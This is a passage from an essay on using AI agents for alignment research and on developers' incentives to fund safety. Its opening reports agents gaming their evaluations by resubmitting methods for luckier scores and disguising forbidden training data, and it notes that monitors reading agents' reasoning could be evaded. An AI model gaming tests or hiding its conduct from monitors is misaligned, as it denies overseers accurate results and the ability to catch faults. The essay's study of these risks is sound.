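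Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had tried to disguise forbidden training data. An AI monitor caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning. Such monitoring may stop working if future models reason in ways nobody can read, or try harder to avoid detection. The large teams of agents that make AI research fast could also make the work less aligned, since Anthropic reports that teams find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

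Some people think these problems rule out the approach. In Carlsmith's account, MIRI's leaders believed in early 2024 that humans weren't yet smart enough to solve alignment, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. Carlsmith thinks this would probably require a very long pause, which he doubts people could achieve. He thinks AI help is dangerous but too valuable to give up without seriously trying to use it.

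### Experiments that take days

Adding researchers doesn't always make an experiment finish sooner. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each needed only about half an hour of training. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and finding a rare one might take many such runs. The researchers expect that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

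If each of the 150 trials took three days and the agents ran five at a time, the search would last 90 days instead of two. A developer with enough chips could run all 150 at once, but then no trial could build on another's results. Building on other results seems to help. Five agents working on flattery closed 23% of the safety gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't, although the researchers ran each version only once.

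### Why a racing developer would use the labour elsewhere

Even if automated researchers were honest and easy to check, developers would still have to assign them to safety work. Carlsmith counts a lack of time and investment among his most serious practical worries and says he has no clever answer.

In the earlier model, cutting safety work can be tempting when a developer's lead is small. Suppose a developer releases a new generation every 12 months, with *a* and *b* at 0.5, and puts 10% of its AI labour into safety. If it cuts that to 1%, its next model comes out about 17 days sooner, but it makes 1.2 corrections in that time instead of four. A developer with a comfortable lead has little reason to make that trade. One with a 64-day lead, like Anthropic's over Moonshot on one test, might consider it, because 17 days is more than a quarter of its lead.

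A regulator could require every developer to keep its share at 10%, so that none would fall behind by complying. Developers could still race with the other 90%, and in Gan's model, labs that have to spend 25% on safety respond by moving faster. But the rule would prevent the worst outcome, in which developers give almost all of the new labour to capability research.

Safety research may also be cheap enough that developers don't have to choose. Wen and colleagues' whole search cost about $18,000, a trivial amount for a company that earns billions of dollars a quarter. But both studies did most of their experiments on small models, and Wen and colleagues' method didn't clearly help a production model. Carlsmith points out that experiments on the early training of large models could quickly become very expensive. A lack of computing power also held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious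 ideas.

Governments and charities could pay for research that developers neglect. A $10 million grant would cover about 550 searches at the price of Wen and colleagues' first one. If outsiders published their methods, every developer could use them at the same time, and none would lose ground by having done the research. But outsiders can usually work only with models that companies have released. For example, only Anthropic, or someone it trusted, could have tested a fix on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8. Companies would also have to adopt the fixes.

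Finally, a leading developer could use its lead to have its AI researchers focus on safety. Carlsmith thinks the best time to do this is when AI can improve safety enormously but can't yet disempower humanity. He calls this period a "sweet spot", though he isn't sure there will be one or that it will last long. Even a 64-day lead would allow about 25 consecutive searches like the 60-hour one on Claude Opus 4.8. For faults that people can measure, AI could therefore make it worthwhile to use even a small lead for safety work.

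But the developer would have to stop using that labour to extend its lead. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment. He suggests that holding back earlier could make it easier to hold back later, because people would have practised working together and built some of the institutions they need.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could depend heavily on how much effort people make. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his personal estimate that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce that risk to 7%.
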